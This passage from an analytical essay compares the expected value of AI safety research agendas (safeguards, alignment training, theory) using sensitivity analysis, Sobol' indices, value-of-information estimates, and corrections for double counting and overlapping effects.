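| Theory: X | 2 | above 10.7 |

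This ranking would change if theory's gross effect were about a third smaller. That could easily be the case, because the estimate concerns systems that nobody has built and is the most speculative in the table. The side effects of safeguards can't plausibly change the ranking, because they would have to remove 16 microdooms of other risks.

Changing one input at a time misses the effect of changing several together. If G for safeguards is 120 and c is 0.6, safeguards are worth 0.4 × (60 − 10) = 20 and overtake theory, although neither change is enough alone. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) warn in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a tutorial on health models, that an input which looks unimportant when varied alone can still be worth learning about.

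### Errors that the agendas share

An analyst who misjudges how strongly developers respond to safer AI will probably make the same mistake for every agenda, so this table adds the same amount to b for all three.

| Added to every b | Safeguards | Training | Theory | Theory's lead over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 18 | 20.8 | 25.2 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 7.8 |
| +0.2 | 6 | 8 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
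| +0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 9 | 9 |

The value of safeguards falls from 18 microdooms to zero, while theory's lead changes by less than 2 and the ranking stays the same. Adding 0.1 to b lowers an agenda's value by 0.1 × (1 − c) × G, which is 3 microdooms for safeguards, 3.2 for training and 2.7 for theory.

Shared errors cancel like this only if they affect the agendas about equally. If developers and misusers don't respond, b is zero for all three agendas and the net effects are 27, 24 and 25.2. Safeguards then rank first, because responses had reduced their net effect the most.

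Environmental scientists face the same problem when they compare products. Henriksson, Heijungs and colleagues (2015), in *Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts*, studied small and large catfish farms in Vietnam, which share much of their supply chain. In each of 1,000 simulated runs, they drew one value for each shared input, such as the emissions from electricity, used it for both kinds of farm, and subtracted one footprint from the other. The footprints were very uncertain, but fish from the small farms had a median footprint 824 kg of CO₂-equivalent per tonne higher. They also report a tiny p-value for this difference, but it is weaker evidence because extra runs would shrink it without adding data about farms.

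### Replacing points with ranges

The analyst can replace the points with ranges by running a simulation like the one in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, with thousands of random draws from a range for each uncertain input. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part of an attack, and the simulation combines them into a range for the total damage. This method estimates a risk, so it could inform G, but it doesn't estimate the value of a research agenda.

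The example below compares only safeguards and theory, and three inputs vary. Every value within a range is equally likely:

- c for safeguards runs from 0.4 to 1.
- G for theory runs from 10 to 50.
- The developers' response is a number from −0.3 to 0.3, which the computer draws once per run and adds to b for both agendas.

Over many runs, safeguards average 12 microdooms and theory averages 19.8, as before, and theory comes out ahead in about 77% of runs. Drawing a separate response for each agenda would overstate the uncertainty in the gap between safeguards and theory by about a sixth.

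The averages match the earlier point estimates because the formula is simple and the computer draws the inputs independently. In more complicated models, the two can differ. Jackson and colleagues estimated how many strokes a city would avoid each year by halving pollution from transport. They got 329 when they used a single best guess for each input, and 375 when they averaged over the uncertainty.

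### Finding the input that decides the ranking

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) describes global sensitivity analysis as dividing the uncertainty in a result among the inputs that cause it. The usual measure is the Sobol' index, the share of the result's variance that comes from a given input. A first-order index measures the input's effect on its own, and a total index adds its interactions with other inputs. The shares in the example are Sobol' indices.

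| Source of uncertainty | Safeguards' value | Theory's value | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| c for safeguards | 57% | 0% | 37% |
| G for theory | 0% | 73% | 53% |
| Developers' response | 32% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Interactions with the response | 11% | 3% | 9% |

The developers' response causes roughly a third of the uncertainty in the value of safeguards, but on its own it causes almost none of the uncertainty about which agenda is better. Its total index for the gap between agendas is still nearly 10%, because a strong response matters more when c is low or theory's G is high.

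Value-of-information analysis estimates how much better the funder's choice would be, on average, if they knew an input exactly. Information is worth something only if it could change the choice. Without more information, the funder picks theory and expects 19.8 microdooms. Knowing theory's G would add about 0.8 microdooms, because the funder would switch to safeguards whenever G was below 19. Knowing c for safeguards would add about 0.4, and knowing all the inputs would add 1.7. Knowing the developers' response would add nothing, since theory leads by about 7 to 9 microdooms on average whatever the response is. But knowing the response would be worth a great deal to someone deciding whether to fund safeguards at all, if its range reached 0.4, where the value of safeguards falls to zero.

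No published comparison of AI safety agendas seems to have used these methods. The nearest is Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which examines whether a lab should take extra computing power for safety research from its customers or from its capability research. The baseline lab, which uses half of its computing power for capability research, gives up less by taking it from customers if they can use all the computing power that the lab frees once the takeoff is over. If capability research uses more than 64%, the lab gives up less by taking it from capability research, however much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62% of its spending on computing power in 2025, and at least 73% in early 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. These figures include free users, so the research share could be lower, and the evidence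 doesn't settle the choice.

Changing the baseline chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% does not change this choice. It lowers the remaining risk under the best customer-funded plan from 51% to 14%, so here too a shared error changes the risk levels but not the ranking.

Gan also considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works and asks what a regulator would gain by learning more before fixing the lab's shares. If customers can use the freed computing power, the regulator's plan leaves the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed plan would. Finding out whether safety work also advances capabilities would remove this loss entirely, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all, so the first is more worth measuring for this decision. Gan assumes that the information is free and perfect, and tests only plans that never change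 the shares.

### When c and b describe the same response

The estimate of c already includes a company's decision to drop its own filter because outsiders have built one. An analyst who sees that the company "responded by cutting safety work" might also raise b from 0.5 to 0.9. This would count one decision twice and reduce the estimated value of safeguards from 12 microdooms to zero. The mistake would affect theory less, because companies have little theory work to drop, so it would widen theory's lead.

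To avoid this, the analyst can use c for who does the safety work and b for what developers and misusers do once it is done. Neither should include the harm that results when the company spends its savings on capabilities.

G can also cause double counting, because people who forecast catastrophes usually assume that companies will do some safety work. If the 100 microdooms already measure what the outside project adds when the company has its own filter, c should be zero, and safeguards are worth 40 microdooms rather than 12. Analysts should therefore state, next to G, what the estimate assumes everyone else will do.

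Even without double counting, c and b may be linked. A company that cares mostly about its product is likely both to build safeguards itself and to turn extra safety into extra capability. If c for safeguards rises and falls exactly with the developers' response in the simulation, the average value of safeguards rises from 12 to 15 microdooms, because the strongest responses happen where the project would have changed little anyway. The most widely used ways of calculating Sobol' indices can't handle linked inputs, according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026). For such cases, *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026), a study of vehicle design, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

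### Where the inputs could come from

An analyst can estimate G by combining tests of a safeguard with expert forecasts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. But a catastrophe in that paper could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction, so these figures can't be converted into microdooms.

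Ratings of research areas are even harder to use. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 technical areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy. An area rated 4 doesn't necessarily reduce risk twice as much as one rated 2. The survey also encouraged experts to rate only areas they knew, which probably favours their own areas. Rankings also depend on the question. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI assets ranks first for importance, while a shared hub of security resources ranks first for cost-effectiveness but isn't in the top ten for importance.

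The best evidence for c would be companies' own budgets, but these are private, so we have to reason from commercial motives, which also affect G. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assess seven alignment techniques and find that the cheap ones, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, suit companies well. Others would make a system much less capable or more expensive, including Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Companies are unlikely to develop it, so c is low, but they are unlikely to use it, so G is low too. If a smaller chance of use halves theory's G to 15, theory is worth 0.9 × (12 − 2) = 9 microdooms and comes last.

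The evidence on b is strongest for safeguards, because the measured lag of open-weight models limits how much misusers lose by switching to them. There is no comparable measurement of how developers respond. For theory, b depends on how developers will respond several years from now, so any estimate is little more than a guess.

X is the easiest input to measure, but converting benchmark points into microdooms requires another guess. Funders don't routinely collect these measurements. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes alignment money as going to projects whose link to capabilities nobody has measured.

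### Why the three effects don't add up

The net effects sum to 46.2 microdooms, but a funder who paid for all three agendas shouldn't expect that total, because the agendas may prevent some of the same harm. Suppose misuse carries 200 microdooms of risk, and safeguards alone would stop half of it and training alone 40%, which gives the gross effects of 100 and 80. If safeguards and training fail independently, together they stop 70%, or 140 microdooms. If training stops only attacks that the safeguards would have caught anyway, the total is 100. The total is 180 only if the two never stop the same attack.

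Dung and Mai point out that ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. In their assessment, reinforcement learning from human feedback shares five of seven general weaknesses with two other techniques, including one that replaces the human raters with an AI. Projects within the alignment-training agenda may therefore overlap more than their separate estimates suggest. Dung and Mai call their assessment highly exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than tests. They also find that AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, and methods that edit a model's internal representations cover almost all of each other's weaknesses. If a catastrophe needs only one unprotected route, using both could reduce risk by more than the sum of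 their separate effects.

The effects of companies' responses to each agenda can't simply be added together either. In the dangerous-valley example, a company releases a model once the chance of catastrophe falls below 20%, and the chance starts at 30%. Suppose safeguards and training would each cut it by 6 points. Either agenda alone leaves the chance at 24%, so the company still doesn't release the model. Together they cut it to 18%, and the company releases it. Estimating each agenda separately gives an effect of zero, which misses the 18% chance of catastrophe that results from pursuing both.

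To avoid these errors, the analyst has to estimate the effect of each agenda alone and of every combination, which takes seven estimates instead of three. The value of adding one agenda is then the difference it makes to the combination other funders are likely to support.
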